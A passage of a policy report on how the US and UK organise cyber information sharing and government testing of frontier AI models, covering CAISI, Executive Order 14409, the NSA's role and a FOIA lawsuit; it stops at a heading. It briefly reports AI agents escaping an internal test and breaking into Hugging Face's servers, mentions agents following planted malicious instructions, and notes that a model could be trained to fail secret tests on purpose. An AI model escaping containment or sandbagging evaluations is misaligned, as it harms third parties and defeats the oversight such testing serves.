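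The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it on 3 February with retroactive effect. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026. In early December it was still due to expire on that date, although the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will not support a long renewal of the Act unless Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. According to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Paul's complaint concerns past work by CISA, the agency, so the delay has little to do with the NSA. The Trump administration shares his criticism of that work but wants Congress to renew the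 Act without conditions. A civilian agency that deals openly with the public can lose political support in ways an intelligence agency usually avoids.

The lapses seem to have slowed sharing without stopping it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the security chief of the health industry's sharing group saw companies become less willing to send threat information to the government, and that some firms involved lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. He also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts.

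### Britain puts its public centre inside GCHQ

Britain made the opposite choice in October 2016, when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre as part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The centre combined GCHQ's information security staff with the national computer emergency response team, which had been in the Cabinet Office, and other groups. Overlap between government bodies was a serious problem. A month before the centre opened, the National Audit Office counted at least 12 bodies in central government with a role in protecting information.

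The merger gave companies one place to go for help, with staff who could read the secret intelligence themselves instead of requesting it from another department. The centre also ran free public services. In its first year or so, by its own figures, the typical time online for a fraudulent website impersonating the British government fell from 42 hours to 10. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence for putting the centre inside GCHQ, because a civilian agency could also have found those sites and asked hosting companies to remove them.

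GCHQ was also easier to accept in this role than the NSA would have been. It is a civilian agency under the foreign secretary, so the American objection to military control did not apply. In 2016 Parliament amended GCHQ's governing statute to give it clear legal authority to advise the general public. According to Greer, the NSA could not directly help even the operators of critical infrastructure.

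The design included several safeguards. The centre had its own headquarters in London and a chief executive who spoke in public. In 2018, GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws and put the centre's chief executive in charge of the committee that oversees those decisions. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the process works. The centre also promised to seek a company's consent before passing details of its breach to the data protection regulator.

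Critics still had grounds for complaint. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ, so moving the emergency team out of the Cabinet Office ended the public's right to request its records. The two missions also came into conflict in November 2018, when the centre's technical director, Ian Levy, and a GCHQ colleague, Crispin Robinson, suggested that messaging companies could silently add a government listener to an encrypted conversation. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined civil liberties groups in an open letter against the idea. At the time, Levy's centre was advising those companies' British customers on how to keep their messages private.

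## The dispute over which agency tests frontier AI models

Britain put its public cyber centre inside GCHQ, but it put the body it created in November 2023 to test AI models in its science department. The United States also began with a civilian agency. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute that month, and it became part of NIST. The government has since renamed it twice, and in 2026 officials fought over whether intelligence agencies should take the lead in testing.

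### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden directed the Commerce Department to develop, through NIST, ways to evaluate AI's harmful capabilities, particularly in hacking and biology. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then set up within NIST, could not require developers to submit models, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

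On 24 October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies. The AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for AI developers and would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Its tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act without human direction. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help carry out cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, took the lead on nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to rules on classified information.

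The memorandum therefore assigned tests of hacking ability to both the institute and the NSA, and divided the work mainly by whether it was classified. From November 2024 they could coordinate through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the institute chaired and the NSA joined. But Biden had not said which agency would lead if the most important of these tests became classified.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained the industry's main contact and still led unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign models, and in September 2025 it published an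 evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI expanded its access to American models and provided for joint research and assessment after release. NIST noted that evaluators from other agencies regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. NSA specialists could therefore contribute classified knowledge to CAISI's tests without the government moving the tests to an intelligence agency.

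### The fight of May 2026

Some of what followed happened in public, but much of the account comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of whom had a stake in the outcome.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | The National Cyber Director proposes a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence | Unnamed sources |
| 8–11 May | The web page on the new agreements disappears | Visible to anyone; the reason comes from unnamed sources |
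| By 9 June | CAISI receives an instruction to stop publishing test results | Press reports; no published instruction |
| 25 June | A House committee votes to put the centre into law | Public vote |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | His own post |
| By 12 October | The White House plans to take in three of the centre's officials | An unnamed White House official |
| By 8 November | The centre's officials are asked to answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

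Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted a centre for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter summarising a Washington Post story. That story, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, relied on two people familiar with a plan that was not yet public. It described an administration sharply split between Commerce officials and national security aides. The phrase "knife fight", which many later accounts repeated, came from one unnamed person.

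Uren reports that the web page about the agreements was removed on Friday 8 May, three days after NIST posted it. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relays a Reuters report, the page showed an error message the following Monday and then redirected to CAISI's site, which did not include the details. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House.

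The page's removal is decent evidence that someone in the White House disliked the announcement, but weaker evidence that the agreements were in trouble. On the day NIST announced them, Politico reported that the administration was considering government vetting of new models before release. By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation. A page advertising that three large companies would submit their models to government testers would have been awkward that week, whichever agency did the testing. CAISI kept operating, and the companies said nothing publicly about the removal.

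Trump settled part of the dispute on 2 June with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. This differed from the arrangement Cairncross had reportedly proposed. Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on military and intelligence uses of AI, which reportedly rescinded NSM-25. He addressed it to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. If NSM-25 has been rescinded, the centre's position as the industry's main contact depends on an instruction from the Commerce Secretary, which he or a successor could withdraw without asking the president.

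### What each side had to offer

Intelligence agencies know things an outside tester cannot. Suppose a new model can write working attacks on one brand of controller used in water treatment plants. A CAISI evaluator could measure how often the attacks succeed. An NSA analyst might also know that a foreign military unit had spent the past year trying to break into that controller, which would make the result far more urgent.

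Time was also short. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* cites several people who said the NSA was already testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from full public release because of its hacking ability. If a company might release a similar model within weeks, the agencies that defend military networks could not wait for another department to finish its report. The headline quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. But he was arguing for early access, which the NSA can have without running the tests, and he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

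Some federal officials also worried that foreign spies would try to steal models the government received before release. This concern helps the intelligence agencies' case a little, because they are used to guarding secrets. It is also a reason to keep few copies of the models, and a second testing centre would probably have meant more.

Commerce's best argument was that it already had a working centre. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with several of the largest developers. A new centre would have had to negotiate its own access and recruit from the same small group of qualified people. Uren acknowledges CAISI's head start and adds that hacking is only one of the dangers. AI companies also worry that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the government's expertise on those lies outside the NSA. He concludes that the intelligence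 agencies should contribute what they know but should not control the whole process.

Companies also had reasons to prefer testing by the Commerce Department, which, unlike the NSA, has no interception mission that might use their models. In May 2026 Anthropic was challenging its supply-chain designation in court against the Department of War, which includes the NSA. Himes did not think the dispute had yet set back the intelligence agencies, but warned that it could become a "massive liability" if it dragged on. Such disputes can disrupt a testing programme that depends on companies' consent, and the Commerce Department had no comparable dispute with Anthropic.

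The evidence that companies trusted CAISI is fairly good. Several signed agreements with it, and OpenAI later urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Developers may also have liked it because it was small and could not block a release, so their approval does not prove that its tests were demanding.

The centre's small size was a weakness. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was evidently Chris Fall, who held the post when NIST announced the May agreements. In the 1980s, Congress also gave NIST little money to carry out its legal role in encryption.

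Most of these arguments are compatible. Secret knowledge is useful in testing, which is a good reason to involve NSA specialists, and CAISI's agreements already allowed for that. The harder disagreement is over who decides what happens to the results, and it became public in June.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as concerns about national security grew. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, referred to "reports" that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models (Budd, 2026). The administration has not published such an instruction, so its exact terms and author are unknown. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped, and in November the Associated Press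 found that they had not resumed.

Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI, in its reports on DeepSeek, had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

The DeepSeek reports show why a general halt is hard to justify. There is a reasonable case for secrecy about an unreleased American model, since a detailed account of what it can attack, and how, could help an adversary. But anyone, including the Chinese government, can download DeepSeek's models and run similar tests, so withholding those results keeps very little from adversaries. American companies choosing a model lose the most, because few of them could do the tests themselves. Officials could have withheld the dangerous details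 and kept publishing comparisons of models that were already public.

Some public work on testing continued after the halt. In July NIST opened a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first to come from the company's partnership with the centre. That month the centre also joined the NSA and CISA in releasing their advice on AI agents. These publications cover how to test models or operate them safely, but they do not replace government reports on what particular frontier models can do, which the centre stopped providing.

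The day before Budd sent his letter, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill with support from both parties. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

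The vote showed that Republicans in Congress did not all share the White House's doubts about the centre, but a committee vote has no legal force. Without a statute, the executive branch can rename, shrink or move the centre on its own. In 1987 Congress protected civilian security standards by requiring the president to announce publicly any decision to overrule Commerce. The centre has no such protection, and an official can stop it from publishing a test result by telephoning.

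### The second renaming and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, whose full name ends in "Super Intelligence", probably because of the order. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

At about the same time, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The administration did not say how it would check whether they kept to it. On 4 October, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal work on AI, consult groups including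 companies, consumers and religious organisations, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force's founding document appears to be a social media post. In November the Associated Press reported, paraphrasing the White House, that Trump had "formally established" the task force, but no executive order or memorandum setting out its powers appears to have become public by early December. Reporters disagreed about who leads it. Most named Clayton, but Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that he shares the job with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) listed four heads and noted that Trump had not said what the task force could do.

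Trump gave Clayton the job of coordinating agencies and said nothing about testing models. Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, are civilians with no intelligence role. The appointments therefore don't show that the plan to move testing to the intelligence agencies eventually succeeded, although Clayton holds the office that would have run Cairncross's proposed centre. Commerce still lost influence, because it has no named member and a coordinator can settle many questions before they reach the agency responsible.

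### Who the centre answers to

White House officials seem to have gained more control over the centre than Clayton has. On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed that an unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

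An unnamed senior Commerce official gave the same website a different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. If so, Cairncross proposed a rival centre under the Director of National Intelligence only about a month after Lutnick offered him a share in the existing one. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which fits this account, though he may simply have written to the people he thought had ordered the halt. Both anonymous officials were defending their own side. The Commerce official's account makes Lutnick look cooperative, while the White House official's makes Commerce look like the obstacle.

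The Associated Press account of 8 November relies on two former officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, but did not describe a formal transfer. The centre still formally belongs to NIST, whose head was also the centre's acting director. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the arrangement.

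Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan technical experts in charge of such institutions. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money, which is a serious argument after two years on a tiny budget. No report has described the White House changing a test result, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change.

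## Classified testing of AI models under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate set of classified tests for one danger, the ability of AI models to break into computers. The NSA director makes the main decision about the tests. The order does not mention CAISI.

### What section 3 requires

Section 3 assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). One was to develop a classified "benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking ability, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

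A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Testers might, for example, give a model 50 practice networks to break into and count its successes. If the threshold were 30, a model that broke into 31 would be covered. The real tasks and threshold are secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The three officials had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The White House text then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director but does not make clear which one. The closest match in the previous sentence is the choice of threshold. DiMolfetta takes the words to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets them as a power to decide when to share results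 with developers. The director probably has the power at least to choose the threshold and decide which models meet it, because the order names nobody else to apply it.

Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and officials in the Department of War. The director does not have to consult Treasury or Commerce. NIST, which is part of Commerce, can comment on the design of the benchmark but therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision.

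Under the voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It may also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that some press reports got this wrong. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

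Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval before release. The clause does not restrict powers that agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Just Security argues that the clause gave up very little, since a licensing system would have needed a statute to authorise it and the order cites none.

### Changes from the May draft

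Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, though some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14. It also had the agencies consult the NIST director directly, while the signed order has them go through the commerce secretary.

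David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. He called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle but "lost the war". The government would still define what counted as a covered model and help choose who received it early.

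Both were right about different things. A company can probably fit 30 days of outside testing into its preparations for a launch, but could hardly fit 90. The shorter period did not reduce the NSA's role, however, and it left the testers much less time to find problems and agree with the developer on fixes.

### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official suggested that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, officials described it to those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

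Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer does not release its weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it. "Employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff, though the reported wording could also mean government employees.

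This definition differs from the order's, which depended only on hacking ability and made no exception for open models. It leaves out every open-weight model, but it may cover more kinds of risk, because a "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons.

The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. If testers discover a dangerous ability in a closed model after its release, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, so testing before release matters more. The framework reportedly also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

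The administration had commercial and diplomatic reasons for excluding open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reported that on the day of the White House meeting, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". Chinese developers, who release many of the best open-weight models, would be unlikely to volunteer for American testing anyway, and the NSA can download their models without asking. The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

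Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the government planned to give details of the framework only to participating companies, which could discourage others from joining because they would not know what they were agreeing to. Officials had also told companies that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* listed what remained unknown, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to Britain because its own institute tests American models.

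### One model from training to release

A company training a closed model does not have to tell the government if its engineers notice that the model has become very good at finding flaws in widely used software. The order allows the company to ask about a model under development, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to launch. The company also cannot calculate how near the model is to a secret threshold, and at this stage it has no decision to contest.

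In the meantime, the company's own staff can use the model. This is a serious gap because a model can do harm before its release. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the agents involved were evaluating an unreleased model. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* proposes closing the gap by making a developer's most capable systems subject to disclosure at any stage of development.

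Before launching a model, a company can voluntarily ask whether it is covered, but the company does not see the tests. The agencies share assessments only "as appropriate", so the company may learn the result without learning which tasks the model completed.

The NSA director then designates the model. The company cannot decline the label, and the order provides no appeal. Even the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s let authors take a disagreement to a committee. The company could send its own test results to the officials whom the director consults. A lawsuit would probably be difficult, because under section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a judge might also find that a label with no legal consequences had not harmed the company. This is a legal interpretation, since no court appears to have considered such a case.

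If a developer never asks for an assessment, the NSA could still test its model after release through an ordinary customer account. The order does not require the developer's consent for an assessment.

The company next decides whether to give the government the model before release. It can refuse, or offer fewer than 30 days of early access. If it agrees, the order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, and for limits on "use". Those limits should determine whether the NSA can only test the model or can also use it for intelligence work. The company can negotiate these terms, but the public has not seen them.

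The order does not cover what happens if, by the thirtieth day, the testers have not finished or disagree with the company about how dangerous the model is. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the company could apparently release the model anyway, knowing that it risked legal and financial retaliation.

The company and the government then choose the trusted partners. If the company proposes 40 customers and officials object to five, the order provides no way to settle the disagreement, though the company could in principle give those five the model anyway. A bank that does not get the model is in a worse position than the company, because it has no published criteria to meet and may never learn that officials considered it.

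Finally, the company releases the model to the public on a date it chooses, without needing approval under the order. Officials can still ask it to wait, as they did with OpenAI before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### The NSA's access and the first covered models

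On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Taken literally, this goes well beyond the order, which provides for early access only to covered models whose developers agree. But "access" can mean anything from a paid account to a copy on the agency's own computers, and Kosiba did not say which he meant. DiMolfetta notes that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that companies had begun to submit models under the framework.

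The NSA already had access to Anthropic's Mythos by other means. According to a *New York Times* report that DiMolfetta cites, the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The model was therefore useful for both of the NSA's missions.

The government has not publicly named any covered frontier model. The best evidence that it has treated at least one model as covered is a list of documents it refused to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which includes 28 records sent to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model".

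These records date from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest came more than five weeks before the framework was complete and one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently approving early recipients before they had finished writing the rules for approval. However, the list does not name the models, and "covered" may not mean that the NSA director had formally designated them.

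### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The list became public because of a lawsuit. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that administers export controls. It does not name the NSA, and the group did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold.

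The group asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, and the terms and participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July under another part of the order. GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software flaws, many of which AI can now find, and coordinates repairs. The information it receives depends on the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior official acknowledged that without those protections the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

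Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump ordered officials to classify only the benchmarking method. The group asked the court to order the agencies to produce the documents or justify withholding them by 30 September, because otherwise each new model would go through a review whose rules outsiders could not examine. The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The website The Information also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

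The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, including the one for classified information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. Perhaps someone classified the framework later, part of it was classified all along, or the official spoke carelessly. The government also relied on the 2015 Act, which shields threat data that companies share. It is not obvious why the Act should cover the government's own rules for testing models.

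The only record about the legal basis was a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump refused to sign the earlier version. The draft included a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government gave a more conventional reason for withholding it, that it contained confidential legal and presidential advice. The government withheld the 28 records about trusted partners, saying that officials had taken the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

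No ruling on these exemptions appears to have become public by early December. Protect Democracy's suit seeks documents and does not ask the court to decide whether the order or the framework is lawful.

### The NSA as author and judge of the test

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark's practice networks were much easier to break into than real ones, every model would look more dangerous than it was, and the agency that made the mistake would also be interpreting the results.

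Hacking is the NSA's field, so its analysts can write more realistic tests than almost anyone else. This is a good reason to have the agency write the tests, but not to let its director also interpret the results without an independent check.

Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, which provides a partial formal check on the NSA, but both may be unable to challenge it. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and judged that Treasury lacked the expertise to lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear what resources the agencies have for the work.

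Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the results, and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would take less to set up and would reveal nothing about the tests.

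### How much needs to be secret

The case for keeping the tasks secret is strong, because developers could otherwise train for them. A company could even avoid the label by teaching its model to fail the tasks while leaving the model's general hacking ability intact.

This argument does not extend to the framework. A university can keep its exam questions secret and still publish who must sit the exam, how long it lasts and how to appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that the framework involved national security and was still evolving. The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish rules and then revise them.

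Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn from the government's tests. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed analyses of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators working on such failures cannot know whether the federal review checks for them. The government also discloses less now that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings.

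### Is participation really voluntary?

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that a developer "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label". The order's text supports his reading, but it attaches no penalty to the label, and a company that ignores the label breaks no rule. The label would matter more if other officials or customers began to rely on it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes a government benchmark as the foundation a mandatory system would need.

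A more serious objection is that companies may not feel free to refuse access. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access to them worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, four days after OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June, so the criticism is not confined to Trump's opponents.

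The administration can answer, correctly as a matter of law, that section 3(c) of the order rules out any licensing power. The order did not authorise the action against Anthropic, which rested on export law, and revoking the order would not prevent another such action. Cairncross has also argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, and that the government therefore needs a flexible way to exchange information with companies.

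OpenAI described its decision in June as the best way to work with the government towards wider access. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". These events do not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear, but a company that expects the government to have other ways of stopping a release has good reason to accept a polite request, regardless of the text of section 3(c).

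The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary system will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the category too narrowly. Both problems can exist together, because large companies with government contracts may feel obliged to participate while a smaller developer with less to lose can stay out.

### Comparison with NSDD-145

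Reagan's 1984 directive, NSDD-145, is the closest precedent because it also responded to a new technical threat by giving the NSA director a central role.

| | NSDD-145 (1984) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Foreign interception and intrusion, as well as terrorists and criminals | AI models that can break into computers |
| Category | "Sensitive, but unclassified" information | "Covered frontier models" |
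| Decision-maker | Agency heads decided what was sensitive; the NSA director could approve security standards | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Reach | Binding on federal agencies; private owners could refuse help | Commercial models; developers can refuse access but not the label |
| Secrecy | Congress debated the wording at open hearings | Public order; secret benchmark and threshold; unpublished framework |
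| Legal force | Presidential directive, with no penalty for private companies | Executive order, with no licensing power |

The 1984 directive gave the NSA more formal power than the 2026 order does, because federal agencies had to follow the standards the NSA's director approved. Under the 2026 order, the director can label a model but cannot make its developer change it, delay it or hand it over.

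The order reaches further into private business than NSDD-145 did. It lets the NSA director judge a commercial product before any agency has bought it, and it involves the government in choosing which customers receive the product first.

"Sensitive" information eventually covered almost anything an agency held. The 2026 category is much narrower, since it likely covers only a few models at present. But if the threshold stays fixed while models improve, more of them will cross it each year, including those of smaller companies that had no part in designing the framework. The NSA director could prevent this by raising the threshold, or speed it up by lowering it, and outsiders would not know.

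Civilian standards-setters lost influence under both NSDD-145 and Executive Order 14409, and they lost more under the 2026 order. The National Bureau of Standards still wrote standards under NSDD-145, while its successor, NIST, only advises on the NSA's benchmark.

Bankers, librarians and members of Congress could read the definition of "sensitive" in Reagan's policy and show that it covered far more than military secrets, which helped persuade the White House to withdraw it. Critics of Trump's order cannot make a similar argument about covered frontier models without access to the threshold. The law Congress passed in 1987 would not help them either, because it and its successors protect civilian control over standards for federal systems and do not cover the testing of commercial products.

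## Contracts, supply-chain designations and export licences applied to AI developers

Executive Order 14409 gave no agency the power to stop a company from releasing a model. In 2026 the government still put heavy pressure on one developer, Anthropic, through its existing powers as a customer and as the licensor of exports. The government's decisions about what to buy and on what terms mostly affect its own use. Export licensing reaches much further, because a company that sells a model online usually has users in many countries.

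### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

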